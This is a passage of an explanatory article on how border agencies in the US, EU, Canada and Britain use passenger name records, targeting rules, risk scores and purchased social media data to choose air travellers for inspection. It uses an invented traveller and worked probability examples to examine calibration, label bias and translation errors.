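# Algorithmic risk scoring of air travellers for border searches: passenger name records, purchased social media data, thresholds and officer discretion

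## What happens to an airline traveller's data before a border inspection?

Border agencies in many countries check airline passengers by computer before the aircraft lands. Airlines send the agencies two files. The passenger name record (PNR) is the booking file an airline or travel agent keeps for a trip. Advance passenger information (API) is the identity and passport data for the people on a flight. The agency's computers compare both files with lists of wanted people and with patterns that analysts associate with terrorism or smuggling, and officers use the results to choose whom to question or search. An agency can also use a statistical model that gives each traveller a risk score, ideally the probability that a search would find a violation, and flags everyone whose score is at or above a chosen number, the threshold.

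A flag only marks a traveller for human attention. When a threshold picks the travellers and an officer signs off, outsiders have trouble telling who decides, because agencies keep much of the practice secret. A European team that evaluated the American system in 2019 recorded in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2021) that the US side supplied some information only on condition that it stay classified.

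In the United States, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), inspects arriving travellers. Staff at its National Targeting Center study passenger data before departure and arrival. Each participating EU state has a Passenger Information Unit that receives and checks the data, then passes the results to the police and other authorities. The Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA) receives both files for everyone on a commercial carrier bound for Canada and uses them to pick people for closer questioning. In Britain, the Home Office, the interior ministry, acts as the passenger information unit, and its Border Force staffs the passport desks.

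### From cargo to passengers

The US Customs Service, CBP's predecessor, built the Automated Targeting System (ATS) to find suspicious cargo. Airlines began to hand over PNR voluntarily in 1997, and the passenger module of ATS went into operation in 1999, according to an official notice that the DHS Privacy Office reprinted in *A Report Concerning Passenger Name Record Information* (2008). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress required airlines to hand over the data. European airlines then faced conflicting legal duties, since EU data protection law generally forbade them to send such data to countries without adequate safeguards. The US and the EU signed an agreement in May 2004. The European Court of Justice annulled it two years later because it rested on the wrong legal authority, and the US and the EU negotiated replacements.

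The public learned of ATS itself in November 2006, when DHS published a notice devoted to it. The Identity Project, a campaign group, argues in *DHS admits problems in disclosing travel surveillance records* (2008) that this was the first disclosure of both ATS and the government's retention of PNR, after at least seven years of illegal operation. DHS maintained that an older notice, for a larger law enforcement database, had already covered ATS and that the new one described no new collection. The group's claim about PNR goes too far, because the 2004 agreement dealt with that data. But it has a better case than DHS on ATS, because a traveller could hardly have learned of a passenger targeting system from a notice about its parent database.

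Europe, which had objected to the American scheme, meanwhile built its own. According to Kuşkonmaz (2026), in *The Never-Ending Story of PNR Profiling and Surveillance of Movement*, a first proposal in 2007 lapsed when the EU's treaties changed, a second followed in 2011, and the Paris attacks of 2015 sped up the legislation. The European Parliament and Council then adopted *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016), known as the PNR Directive. By then the practice was spreading beyond Europe and North America, and in 2017 the United Nations Security Council obliged all states to collect and use PNR.

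### The booking

Ana, an invented traveller, lives in Lisbon and is flying to Newark with a friend to visit her brother. Her travel agent creates a passenger name record (PNR). The annex to the PNR Directive, *Passenger name record data as far as collected by air carriers* (2020), lists the fields that airlines must pass on if they hold them, and the Home Office's *Passenger name record data* gives a similar list for Britain. Ana's PNR might look like this.

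| Field | Ana's booking |
|---|---|
| Record locator | One booking code for both travellers |
| Date of reservation | Four days before departure |
| Travel dates and itinerary | Lisbon to Newark, back ten days later |
| Names | Ana and her friend Rui |
| Address, telephone, e-mail | The travel agency's own number |
| Payment and billing address | Her brother's card, billed to New Jersey |
| Frequent flyer details | None |
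| Travel agency | A small office near her home |
| Travel status | Confirmed, not yet checked in |
| Split or divided booking | Rui changes his return, so the agent splits the file |
| Seat and baggage | Two aisle seats, one bag each |
| General remarks | Free text; for a child flying alone, the guardian's details |

Airlines create passenger name records (PNR) "to fill seats and collect revenue", according to the DHS Privacy Office, and nobody designed them for police work. Each airline has adapted its reservation system to its own needs, so CBP receives different fields in different formats and must convert them to a common layout before officers can read them. Gaps are normal because EU legislators did not require airlines to collect anything extra, and the CBSA asks only for what they already record. A misspelt street or a travel agency's telephone number in place of the traveller's doesn't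 affect the sale, so nobody has much reason to correct it. The Privacy Office says CBP does not make a final decision about a traveller from PNR because the information is not complete or accurate enough.

The same file can still show an analyst who is travelling with Ana, who paid, where the payer lives and how late she booked, none of which is in her passport. If a travel agent books a group of twenty, all twenty can be in one record. A separate part of the file lists changes to the booking. US officials told the European Commission's team that PNR data shows legs of a journey missing from their other sources. They also said they search old records once they have identified a new suspect, so Ana's booking remains useful to them after she has flown home.

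Advance passenger information (API) is narrower and more dependable than the passenger name record (PNR), since most of it comes from a travel document. A 2005 US notice on GovInfo lists the traveller's full name, date of birth, citizenship, passport number, issuing country and expiry date, country of residence and, where applicable, address in the United States. PNR data is created at booking and API data at check-in, according to *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024). Agencies want both because the passport data can confirm whose booking they are looking at. EU rules adopted in December 2024, which are still being introduced, link the two files more closely. They add the PNR record locator, seat and baggage to the API list and route the data through one central EU system, according to the European Commission's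 *Passenger name record (PNR)*.

### From the airline to the state

Ana's data goes to two governments. The Portuguese unit receives it because the PNR Directive covers flights leaving the EU as well as those arriving. CBP receives it because the US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) requires airlines to give the agency access to any PNR data they already have on a passenger's identity and travel plans.

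The timing matters because people change their bookings. Under the Directive, the airline sends PNR between 24 and 48 hours before departure and again once boarding has closed. Under the arrangement the DHS Privacy Office reviewed in 2008, CBP took its first copy 72 hours before departure and then received updates. One of those updates would include Rui's changed return flight. Ana booked four days ahead, so her booking would be in the first copy.

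Officers could not read all these files unaided. According to the European Commission's evaluation, 968,914 commercial aircraft brought more than 135.7 million travellers to the United States in fiscal year 2019, or roughly 370,000 people a day. Software has to do the first sorting, and it can flag a traveller in three ways.

Watchlist matching requires no prediction because the software only compares a traveller's details with those of listed people, for example in the US government's Terrorist Screening Database or among outstanding warrants. If Ana has the same name and birth date as a wanted woman, the software flags her, and an officer then has to find out whether she is that woman.

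A targeting rule is a fixed combination of traits, written by analysts, that flags every traveller who fits it. Canada calls these rules scenarios, and the EU calls them pre-determined criteria. Real rules are secret, but an invented example might flag anyone who books less than a week ahead, through one of several named agencies, with a card in another person's name. This rule would flag Ana even though nobody suspects her of anything. The EU's legislators wrote that assessing PNR allows the authorities to identify people they did not previously suspect. They also asked for criteria that minimise the number of innocent people wrongly identified, but gave no figure.

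A risk score is a number produced by a model. In 2006 commentators described ATS as scoring every traveller, as it scored every shipment. DHS denied this in its revised notice of August 2007 and again in its *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017), saying that ATS scores cargo and vehicles but not travellers who match a rule. DHS adds that in some places ATS automatically holds a shipment whose score exceeds a set threshold, so the clearest official example of a threshold in ATS concerns freight. The PNR Directive likewise provides for comparing PNR data with databases and criteria, and has no provision on scores. The Home Office refers to "risk assessment" before arrival, a phrase that could cover any of these methods.

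### Four terms for judging a flag

The terms used for scoring are useful even when an agency relies on rules, because a rule also flags some people and not others. Suppose a model gives Ana a score of 0.01, meaning a one per cent chance that a search would find a violation, and gives the man behind her 0.03. The system flags only him if the threshold is 0.02, and both of them if it is 0.01.

Suppose that 10,000 travellers land at the airport that day and 10 of them are carrying something illegal. The base rate, the share of all travellers who are in violation, is 0.1 per cent. The system flags 200 people, 6 of them in violation, so the hit rate of the flags is 3 per cent. The other 194 are false positives, flagged travellers who have done nothing wrong. Because so few travellers are in violation, these false positives make up 97 per cent of the flags, even though fewer than 2 per cent of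 innocent arrivals are flagged.

For searches, the hit rate instead means the share of searched travellers on whom officers find a violation. If officers search only 50 of the 200 flagged travellers and catch 4 people, the hit rate is 8 per cent. That is higher than the 3 per cent rate for all flagged travellers, but it leaves out the 150 whom nobody searched, including two offenders.

### The officers

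A targeting officer reviews the software's flags before the traveller lands. In the American system, according to DHS, CBP officers check the first match with a rule and any later ones to confirm that the agency is still interested in the person. They search other databases and can view the results together on one screen. Some work at the National Targeting Center and others in Passenger Analytical Units at the ports of entry. Each EU state instead concentrates the analysis in a single national unit, whose staff must review each automatic match individually before passing it on. The officer who opens Ana's file might drop the matter after noticing that the cardholder has her surname and lives at the address where she says she will stay, or might let the flag stand.

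In Newark, Ana meets a frontline officer at the first desk, who verifies her identity and either admits her or refers her to secondary inspection, a longer questioning or search in another room. The officer can refer her even if she hasn't been flagged, because CBP officers also judge for themselves whether someone warrants more scrutiny. An officer who releases a flagged traveller or searches an unflagged one overrides the software. In principle, two people can depart from the software's output, although the first works largely from the same records that triggered the flag.

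US officials gave the European team an example of the process working as they intend. In January 2015 DHS sent a man to secondary inspection because his PNR matched the known methods of terrorists. A review of his electronic device revealed images related to terrorist activities, which he could not explain, and DHS referred him to another law enforcement agency. The European Commission's account mentions no charge or conviction. The case is good evidence that a booking file can lead officers to someone they would otherwise have let through. To judge the pattern that flagged him, one would also need to know how many other travellers matched it, were sent to secondary inspection and had nothing suspicious on their devices.

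## How does a passenger name record become a risk flag?

The best public account of how an agency writes such a pattern comes from Canada. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada audited the national security side of the CBSA's passenger targeting in *Canada Border Services Agency* (2017). The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), a watchdog, read internal files and watched a live demonstration for its *Review of Air Passenger Targeting by the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA)* (2022). The public version of that review omits the patterns but describes the process around them.

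In 2019–20 the Canada Border Services Agency received data on 33.9 million air travellers. Self-service kiosks processed 65 per cent of arrivals that year, which gave officers fewer chances to assess travellers in person. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency concluded that the border agency had come to rely more on selecting people for scrutiny before they land.

### Writing a scenario

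Canada calls its targeting rules "scenarios", and they usually start from people whom officers have already caught. Analysts at the CBSA's National Targeting Centre look up the booking and passport data of people involved in recent seizures and arrests, and compare it with older cases. They also use reports from liaison officers abroad, bulletins from partner agencies, and open sources, including academic articles and newspaper opinion pieces.

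The analyst then turns raw data into something the software can test. In NSIRA's example, the date of birth is a data field, the traveller's age is the indicator the analyst derives from it, and "between 18 and 50" is the parameter a scenario might set for that indicator.

Suppose that in one month, officers in Toronto catch several drug couriers whose bookings look alike. An analyst might then write a scenario like the invented one below. The last column shows how Ana would fare if she were flying to Toronto instead of Newark.

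| Data field | Indicator | Parameter | Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | Age | 18 to 50 | 34, matches |
| Date of reservation | Days between booking and departure | Fewer than 7 | 4, matches |
| Payment | Cardholder is the passenger | No | Brother's card, matches |
| Itinerary | Length of stay | 5 days or fewer | 10 days, no match |

The software does not flag Ana, because a traveller has to match every parameter. If the analyst had allowed stays of up to two weeks, the software would have flagged her. The scenario contains no probability and therefore no threshold in the strict sense, but an analyst who widens or narrows a parameter changes how many people the software flags.

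Before a scenario goes live, the analyst fills in a template, naming the law the traveller might be breaking. A separate unit checks that the draft is complete, isn't a duplicate, uses suitable data fields and complies with the limits on PNR. Canadian regulations allow the CBSA to use PNR only to find people who have or may have committed a terrorism offence or a serious transnational crime. To count as a serious transnational crime, an offence must, among other conditions, carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

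These checks missed some problems. In at least 28 scenarios active in May 2021, NSIRA could not tell from the paperwork why the suspected offence met the four-year condition. At least 20 cited three or more grounds for refusing entry without explaining why each applied. Four years earlier, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada had found that the CBSA launched national security scenarios without the formal privacy and human rights reviews it had promised.

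The software itself lets analysts search for anything they can express in booking fields. Between January and June 2021, the CBSA used PNR to target people who had passed through countries with many COVID-19 cases. According to NSIRA, the Customs Act allowed this but the PNR regulations did not. The CBSA applies those regulations to the whole programme as a matter of policy.

### From a match to a target

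Once a scenario is live, the CBSA's Passenger Information System compares it with the data of every passenger on every inbound flight. When a passenger matches, the system flags them and sends their details to a targeting officer. If the scenario concerns national security, the CBSA also automatically sends the passenger's details to CBP in the United States as a query.

The targeting officer searches Canadian government databases and open sources, including social media, and can ask other departments for information. The officer tries to "negate" the risk, the CBSA's word for finding a reason to drop the matter. If that fails, the officer issues a target, an instruction to frontline officers at the airport to send the traveller to secondary inspection.

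Under this arrangement, the officer clears Ana only after finding enough evidence in her favour, even if there is no new evidence against her. A traveller with a sparse record could therefore be harder to clear than one with a long, unremarkable record.

A target lists the traveller's identity and flight, the law they may be breaking, and the details the targeting officer considered risky. It matters to frontline officers because the databases at their desks don't show API or PNR data, so without a target they might never learn who paid for Ana's ticket.

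According to figures from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the CBSA ran 188 national security scenarios in the year to 31 January 2017. They matched about 60,000 travellers, or about one in 500 of the some 29 million who flew to Canada annually. Targeting officers issued 552 targets, dropping more than 99 per cent of the matched travellers.

So in this programme most flagged passengers were not searched, usually because targeting officers had ruled them out. The figures cannot show whether the officers ruled out the right people. NSIRA reports a much higher share of passengers becoming targets in 2019–20, at 15 per cent of those selected for a full risk assessment. That figure is not limited to national security, and the two counts may start from different points in the process.

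Officers can also use PNRs to choose targets without any flag from the software. In the CBSA's Flight List Targeting, an officer picks a flight that seems risky, reads the passenger list and selects people by judgement. NSIRA says the officer works from a personal "mental model" of a high-risk passenger, based on the same intelligence used to write the scenarios.

This manual method was much harder to check. NSIRA examined 59 targets that began with a flight list and could clearly identify a terrorism offence or serious transnational crime in only 29 of them. Officers had not recorded why they first picked each passenger. A scenario at least leaves a written rule that a reviewer can read and criticise, an advantage of automation that critics of these systems tend to overlook.

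### Does the American system score passengers?

Canada's CBSA used to give each air traveller a risk score, and officers reviewed travellers with high scores. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the CBSA replaced the scores with scenarios to fulfil a commitment to screen travellers in the same way as the United States. It modelled the new method on CBP's Automated Targeting System (ATS).

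DHS and its critics have long disputed whether ATS scores travellers. Canada gave up scoring to make its system more like the US one, which suggests that ATS did not score passengers at the time.

Everyone agrees that ATS scores cargo, and its method there shows how scoring differs from matching. Analysts give each rule a weight, and the software adds up the weights of the rules that a shipment matches. In an invented example with a limit of 60, a container might get 30 points for an unknown importer and 40 for goods that rarely come from the stated country. Together these would put it over the limit, though neither would alone. A passenger scenario instead describes a whole pattern, which a traveller either fits or does not.

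DHS has described the system in a series of privacy impact assessments, the documents US agencies use to explain what a system does with personal data. Four of them are relevant here.

| Date | What DHS wrote about travellers |
|---|---|
| 22 November 2006 | ATS treats people equally "in developing any individual's risk assessment score" |
| 3 August 2007 | The passenger module "does not use a score to determine an individual's risk level" |
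| 1 June 2012 | The passenger module assesses people by "uniform and user-defined rules"; cargo gets scores |
| 13 January 2017 | Travellers who match targeting scenarios "are not assigned scores" |

The critics' claim probably comes from DHS's own wording. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Automated Targeting System* (2006) contained the phrase "risk assessment score", and the American Civil Liberties Union's briefing *Automated Targeting System* (2006) warned of a computer-generated score that the government would keep for 40 years. This was a fair reading of the text, but the assessment's description of the passenger module itself mentioned only a "risk assessment" based on rules.

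In *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Automated Targeting System* (2007), DHS added a denial that it scored travellers. It explained that a traveller's risk assessment was an analysis of the scenarios he or she had matched on a given flight. But DHS kept an older sentence about an individual's "risk assessment score" three pages earlier, so the document supported both the claim that travellers were scored and the claim that they were not.

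DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Automated Targeting System* (2012) reserved scores for cargo, and the 2017 update explicitly distinguished cargo from travellers. A later copy of that update, which includes an addendum on Uniting for Ukraine, a 2022 American programme, repeats the denial that travellers are scored. Outside accounts also describe rules. Just Security, which is critical of the system, describes it as matching people to patterns of behaviour, and FedScoop's *Pre-flight screening programs need better metrics, baselines* describes CBP's pre-departure targeting as rules-based.

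This evidence indicates that since at least August 2007, ATS has matched air passengers to rules and lists without giving them a numerical score. The 2006 wording is too vague to show what it did before then.

Some reports of scoring concern other systems or other people. *Automated Targeting System*, a page from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, attributes the scoring of air travellers to the Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers for threats to aircraft. According to DHS, ATS also ranks suspected visa overstayers by priority for immigration investigators, so it does rank some people, though not arriving passengers. A federal IT listing that HigherGov reproduces under the heading *CBP* attributes "predictive models" to ATS without specifying whether they apply to passengers, freight or both. That phrase is the best reason to leave open whether ATS scores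 arriving passengers today.

DHS's denial that it scores travellers also means less than it may seem to. DHS defines the risk assessment by the scenarios that a traveller matched, and an officer could reasonably worry more about someone who matched four than about someone who matched one. Some rules apply nationally, but users can write others for local operations, and DHS's assurance of equal treatment covers only people at the same port in the same period. Ana might therefore be flagged in Miami but not in Newark.

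### What a learned model does differently

A learned model gets its pattern from the results of past inspections. Each past traveller becomes a row of numbers, called features, drawn from the booking, such as how many days ahead the person booked, whether someone else paid, and how long the stay was. Each row also has a label, which is 1 if officers found a violation and 0 if they did not. The computer then searches for the combination of features that best predicts the labels.

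One standard method, logistic regression, gives each feature a weight and converts the total into a probability. With only two features, an invented model might look like this:

z = −6 + 0.8 × (booked within a week) + 1.1 × (someone else paid)

risk score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Ana booked late and her brother paid, so z is −4.1 and her score is about 0.016, or 1.6 per cent. If neither statement is true of a traveller, the score is about 0.25 per cent. The computer sets the weights at −6, 0.8 and 1.1 because these values make the recorded results most probable under the model.

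The Toronto scenario did not flag Ana because one trait, her ten-day stay, did not match. A model that included length of stay might give her a lower score for those ten days, but they would not rule her out. The model can also weigh dozens of features that no analyst would think to combine, but it gives the officer a number that is harder to question than a written pattern.

The score can be read as a probability only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 2 per cent of travellers who score about 0.02 turn out to be in violation. An agency can check this by counting the violations found among, for example, 5,000 searched travellers with scores near 0.02. If officers found 100, the model is well calibrated at that level. If they found only 40, the true rate was 0.8 per cent, and the score was two and a half times the true rate.

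A badly calibrated model can still rank people correctly by risk, so it may be adequate for an agency that wants to search the 200 riskiest passengers on a given day. But an agency that adopts a rule such as "search anyone with at least a 2 per cent chance of a violation" will search many people who do not meet that standard.

### Why search results make poor labels

The labels are the weak point, because they record only what an agency found on the people it searched. The thousands of travellers it didn't search have no label, and some of them were smuggling.

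Suppose routes A and B each bring 10,000 travellers a year, and 1 per cent of travellers on each route are carrying drugs. For historical reasons, officers search ten times as many people from route A as from route B.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Carrying drugs | 100 | 100 |
| Searched, chosen at random | 1,000 | 100 |
| Caught | 10 | 1 |
| Caught, as a share of all travellers | 0.1% | 0.01% |
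| Caught, as a share of those searched | 1% | 1% |

If the agency labels every passenger who wasn't caught as innocent, route A looks ten times as dangerous as route B. The entire difference comes from where officers searched. If the agency then moves all 1,100 searches to route A, it will catch about 11 people there and nobody on route B, and the next model will rate route B as completely safe.

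Training the model only on people who were searched solves the problem in this example, since the hit rate is 1 per cent on both routes. This works because the officers in the example chose whom to search at random, but real officers do not. Suppose officers on route B search only people who look nervous, and 10 of the 100 people searched have drugs. The airline's data does not record nervousness, so a model that uses only the route will give everyone on route B a score of 10 per cent, ten times the true figure.

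The usual calibration check would not expose the mistake. The agency would compare the predicted 10 per cent with its search results, find the same rate, and conclude that the model was accurate, even though it is accurate only for nervous passengers on route B and badly wrong for the rest.

Chance also causes errors. If officers search 100 random people on route B, they have more than a one in three chance of catching nobody, even though 100 smugglers use the route. If the agency then stops searching there, it will never discover its error.

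The remedy is to search a small random sample of travellers regardless of score. These searches give unbiased labels for people whom both the model and the officers would have let through. They are also expensive and hard to justify to the people searched. If one traveller in a thousand is in violation, 10,000 random searches will find about ten violators.

Hand-written scenarios have the same problem in a milder form. The CBSA uses the results of secondary inspections to refine its scenarios, a process it calls the "targeting cycle". A scenario that sends officers to search passengers from one city will produce seizures from that city, and analysts may take those seizures as proof that the scenario was right. The problem is milder because analysts, unlike a model that uses only inspection results, also have tips from partner agencies and liaison officers, some of which don't depend on whom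 the CBSA has searched before.

An agency must also decide what counts as a success. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the CBSA counted immigration problems, contraband and even cases where a partner agency had only asked for information as successes for its national security scenarios. A model trained on labels like these would learn to find people with irregular papers or undeclared goods, but officers would receive its score as a measure of the threat to national security.

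### Tools for building models

DHS has paid for software that makes such models easier to produce. In August 2018 it awarded DataRobot, a Virginia company, $200,000 to test automated machine learning that would assess individual travellers' risk, according to Nextgov's *DHS Funds Machine Learning Tool to Boost Other Countries' Airport Security* (2018). The prototype was the clearest American plan to predict the risk of individual air passengers, and it was meant for the Global Travel Assessment System, a program that CBP gives free to foreign governments that lack a system of their own.

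DHS wanted to build predictive models for that system faster, because specialists took so long that a model might be out of date when they finished, according to HSToday's *DHS Awards Virginia Company $200K to Begin Automated Machine Learning Prototype Test*. By early 2019 CBP was using DataRobot's technology against drug smuggling and to ease lawful trade and travel, according to DHS's *Snapshot* (2019). Neither use necessarily involves scoring passengers.

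DHS, which funds the company through its own start-up programme, also claims that the product makes models faster and more accurate. The gain in speed is plausible, since the software automates work that specialists did by hand. Greater accuracy is harder to accept for border searches, because a faster tool trained on the same inspection results will reproduce their gaps.

### Canada's Traveller Compliance Indicator

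The CBSA built its own predictive tool, the Traveller Compliance Indicator, and has piloted it at six land ports of entry since 2023, according to CP24's *Border agency expands use of tool to identify ‘higher-risk travellers’*. Drivers have no airline booking for the trip, so the tool began without PNR. The agency plans to have it at all land crossings by late 2027. A spokesperson, Luke Reimer, gave no date for airports or seaports.

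The tool combines data the CBSA already holds in several systems and flags travellers at higher risk of breaking border requirements. It does this in real time, whereas a targeting officer can study an air passenger's file during the flight. The frontline officer then decides whether to refer the traveller to secondary inspection. Reimer stressed that the tool is "just that, an indicator" and does not determine the outcome. Ebrahim Bagheri, a University of Toronto professor who works on responsible AI, describes it as a system for building risk scores. In the statements CP24 quotes, the CBSA does not explain how it calculates the indicator or where it sets the cut-off for a flag.

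The CBSA expects the tool to reduce the number of referrals that find nothing. This is a sensible goal, but the agency could meet it just by referring fewer people, even if it chose them no better than before. To know whether the indicator improves its choices, the CBSA would also have to find out how many violators it doesn't refer, which requires some random searches. Reimer supplied figures showing that secondary inspections had held steady or fallen over the previous year. These figures provide little evidence about the tool's effect, since traffic and staffing also affect the number of inspections.

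Bagheri's main worry is that the tool will reproduce biases in the agency's historical data. The CBSA replies that it will monitor performance across different groups of travellers and keep working to reduce bias. However, if it measures performance only by search results, its monitoring, like the model, will lack data on the people in each group who were not searched. Bagheri wants independent experts to examine the system, arguing that its builders have already removed the biases they could see.

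The tool cost about 15.3 million Canadian dollars to build, and the CBSA expects to spend about 700,000 a year on development and maintenance once it is in full use. Cost is therefore unlikely to stop the CBSA from using it in airports. If the agency does, it will again rate air travellers individually, as it did before it adopted scenarios to match the American system.

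## What does purchased social media data add to the assessment?

Booking rules and Canada's indicator use records that airlines and border agencies already hold. In the United States, CBP also buys social media data (posts, profiles and links between accounts) or tools that search for it. Its officers use these tools mainly to look up particular people, and sometimes to find travellers worth inspecting. The documents CBP and DHS have released do not show purchased posts being used in risk scores for air passengers.

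### What CBP buys

CBP mostly buys access to search tools. Babel X, from the company Babel Street, covers more than 52 social media platforms, ordinary websites and the dark web. Fivecast ONYX, from an Australian company, can start with a few biographical details, collect everything an account has posted and map the owner's contacts. According to 404 Media's *The A.I. Surveillance Tool DHS Uses to Detect ‘Sentiment and Emotion’*, Fivecast also advertises the ability to find "risk terms and phrases" in several languages and to chart emotions such as anger and disgust over time. The payments to Fivecast that 404 Media lists, from August 2019 to September 2022, total about $3.4 million.

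Marketing material is weak evidence of how officers use a product. CBP told 404 Media that it analyses open source information about travellers it believes may threaten public safety, national security or lawful trade, which suggests that it looks at people who have already attracted attention. In a later document, quoted in 404 Media's *The AI Tools CBP Is Using to Scan Social Media*, CBP credits Fivecast ONYX with improving its "tactical targeting, analysis and vetting". CBP does not mention emotions in the quoted passage.

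CBP's largest known contract of this kind, with the data broker LexisNexis Risk Solutions, was worth about $3 million in its first year and could reach $15.9 million if CBP extends it into 2027, according to The Record's *Customs and Border Protection acquired ‘huge amount of surveillance power’* (2023). The package includes address histories, jail bookings and telephone data as well as social media, and officers can search for many people in one batch. Babel X powers the social media search, according to contract papers described in The Intercept's *LexisNexis Sold Powerful Spy Tools to U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2023). LexisNexis told The Record that it does not supply Babel X to CBP, but the dispute matters little here because CBP has also used Babel X directly.

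### A search in Babel X

CBP described its Babel X pilot for the National Targeting Center in a DHS *Privacy Threshold Analysis*, a form that staff fill in to work out which privacy rules apply to a project.

An officer can search in English for a name, phrase or hashtag and get results in other languages, or draw a boundary on a map and see public posts from or about that area. However, CBP wrote that it mainly looks up telephone numbers, e-mail addresses and usernames. A search can return social media content, images, employment history, internet addresses and locations attached to public posts. A search for a telephone number sometimes also returns the owner's name, home address and Social Security number, because the tool combines public posts with commercial records.

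Suppose an officer wants to know more about Ana and searches for the telephone number in her PNR. That number belongs to her travel agency, so the search may bring up the agency's accounts, or its owner's. The officer would do better to start with the e-mail address on her application for ESTA, the online permit that visa-waiver visitors need.

CBP said it runs such searches to find "derogatory" information, which counts against a person, and "confirmatory" information, which supports what the agency already believes or has been told. It added that it does not act on Babel X results alone. It keeps personal information only if an officer enters it in a CBP system, such as ATS or the law enforcement database TECS, and links it to an individual.

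CBP then keeps the findings for 75 years. Ana is 34, so an officer's note about one of her posts could stay on file until she is 109. Babel Street stores the search query indefinitely but does not keep the results.

### Does a post change the score, the review or the watchlist?

A model could use purchased social media posts to calculate a traveller's score, a targeting officer could read them after the traveller is flagged, or an agency could use them to add someone to a watchlist.

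The officer's review is the best documented of these. CBP's account of Babel X describes officers who already have a telephone number or username and want to know more about its owner. DHS's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis* (2025), an entry in the department's AI inventory reproduced on a third-party website, describes similar work with NexisXplore. The software translates text, recognises objects in images and suggests possible matches, which an analyst checks by hand. It can also find telephone numbers and e-mail addresses that CBP did not have, which the analyst then compares with government databases.

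The inventory lists NexisXplore as in operation since 1 January 2025, but its pre-deployment testing, impact assessment, independent review and operator training are all still listed as "in progress". DHS acknowledges that the software might mislabel an object, but says that an officer reviews every result and considers other evidence. That is a real safeguard, though a post could still change the decision about a traveller when combined with other evidence.

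Social media can also start an inquiry. DHS lists identifying travellers for further inspection among the benefits of NexisXplore. An older DHS form, also titled *Privacy Threshold Analysis*, covers a pilot involving ESTA and mentions people who may face closer questioning on arrival. Most of the form is blacked out, so we can't tell whether software or officers picked these people.

The evidence suggests that purchased social media data does not feed into passenger scores. On the Babel X form, CBP appears to have ticked "No" when asked whether the project looks for predictive patterns of terrorist or criminal activity. ATS can hold an officer's findings, so a targeting rule could in principle use them, but that is an inference from where CBP stores the data.

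Other immigration agencies have come closer to scoring. Files released by USCIS (2020), the agency that decides applications for residence and citizenship, describe a pilot with people who had entered on fiancé visas. USCIS used scores from a commercial application to select cases for manual review. In 2017, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which handles deportations, sought machine learning that would draw probabilistic conclusions about visa applicants from public information, including social media. It dropped the idea in 2018 because no vendor could supply the technology, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Language software has improved greatly since then, so the technical obstacle may now be much smaller. Neither project used PNR to choose air passengers for a border search.

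The released documents do not show CBP using a purchased post to put a traveller on the US government's terrorist watchlist. Babel X users can set up "hotlists", but these contain events or terms to monitor. A hotlist alerts an officer to new posts, and the officer decides whether to keep anything. If the officer saves a finding under a person's name in ATS or TECS, it could affect how CBP treats that person on a later trip, much as a watchlist entry would.

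### Where the errors enter

An officer has to get several things right to learn anything useful about a traveller from a post, starting with whose account it is. People share names, change telephone numbers and use nicknames online. Photographs and friends can help identify the account's owner, but only if the account is public and the officer has something to compare them with. An error at this stage is especially harmful because the officer would attribute the post to the wrong person even after interpreting it perfectly.

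Translation also causes errors. In Portugal, *bomba* can mean a bomb or a petrol station. If Ana writes that she will meet Rui "na bomba", meaning at the petrol station, a poor translation would read "at the bomb". Translation software does better with more context, which a six-word post to a friend rarely provides.

Even a correct translation may leave the tone unclear. Fivecast's demonstration begins with phrases such as "civil war 2", which the American Boogaloo movement uses, but a journalist writing about the movement would use them too. According to Computer Weekly's *The ethical challenges of America’s social media vetting policy*, AI tools still cannot always recognise sarcasm or exaggeration, and some have shown strong bias in flagging Arabic posts for terrorism. Charts of emotion are also hard to interpret, since many lawful travellers are angry about something. The American Civil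 Liberties Union's Patrick Toomey calls such tools "junk science". The label is too sweeping for a tool that finds accounts, but it is fair criticism of anyone who treats an angry post as a sign of danger without testing whether it predicts anything.

### How much is one post worth?

Suppose that 10 per cent of violators and 2 per cent of other travellers have written a certain kind of post, which makes it five times as common among violators. Of 10,000 arriving travellers, 10 are violators. About 1 of those 10 and about 200 of the others will have written such a post. If an officer finds one on an account that is certainly Ana's, the probability that she is a violator rises from 0.1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

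Bayes' rule gives the same answer. It multiplies the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the evidence is among violators:

1/999 × 5 = 5/999, or a probability of about 0.5 per cent.

Now suppose the account match is right only 70 per cent of the time. In the other 30 per cent of cases the officer is reading a stranger's posts. Strangers write this kind of post at the ordinary rate of 2 per cent, whatever Ana is carrying. The chance that the officer finds one is therefore:

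- if Ana is in violation, 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 2% = 7.6%
- if she is not, 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 2% = 2%

The likelihood ratio falls from 5 to 3.8, and the probability that Ana is in violation falls to about 0.38 per cent. Officers would still connect about 200 innocent travellers with such a post, but about 60 of them would not have written the post.

The post is more useful if the officer looks for it after a traveller has been flagged. In the earlier example, 3 per cent of flagged travellers were in violation. The results below assume that the post is as informative about flagged travellers as about everyone else.

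| Traveller | Before the search | Post found, certain match | Post found, 70% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any arrival | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Already flagged | 3% | 13.4% | 10.5% |

There is therefore a reasonable case for checking social media after a flag, but a much weaker one for searching the posts of everyone on board. Finding nothing does little to help a flagged traveller, because 90 per cent of violators haven't written such a post either. Even if the account is certainly the traveller's, finding nothing on it lowers the probability of a violation only from 3 per cent to about 2.8 per cent.

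The factor of five is an assumption, and it may be too high if the software makes mistakes. If mistranslation raised the share of innocent travellers who seem to have written such a post from 2 to 4 per cent, and left the share of violators unchanged, the ratio would drop to 2.5. To measure the true ratio, CBP would need to compare how often such posts appear among known violators and among a random sample of ordinary travellers.

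### Has screening social media helped?

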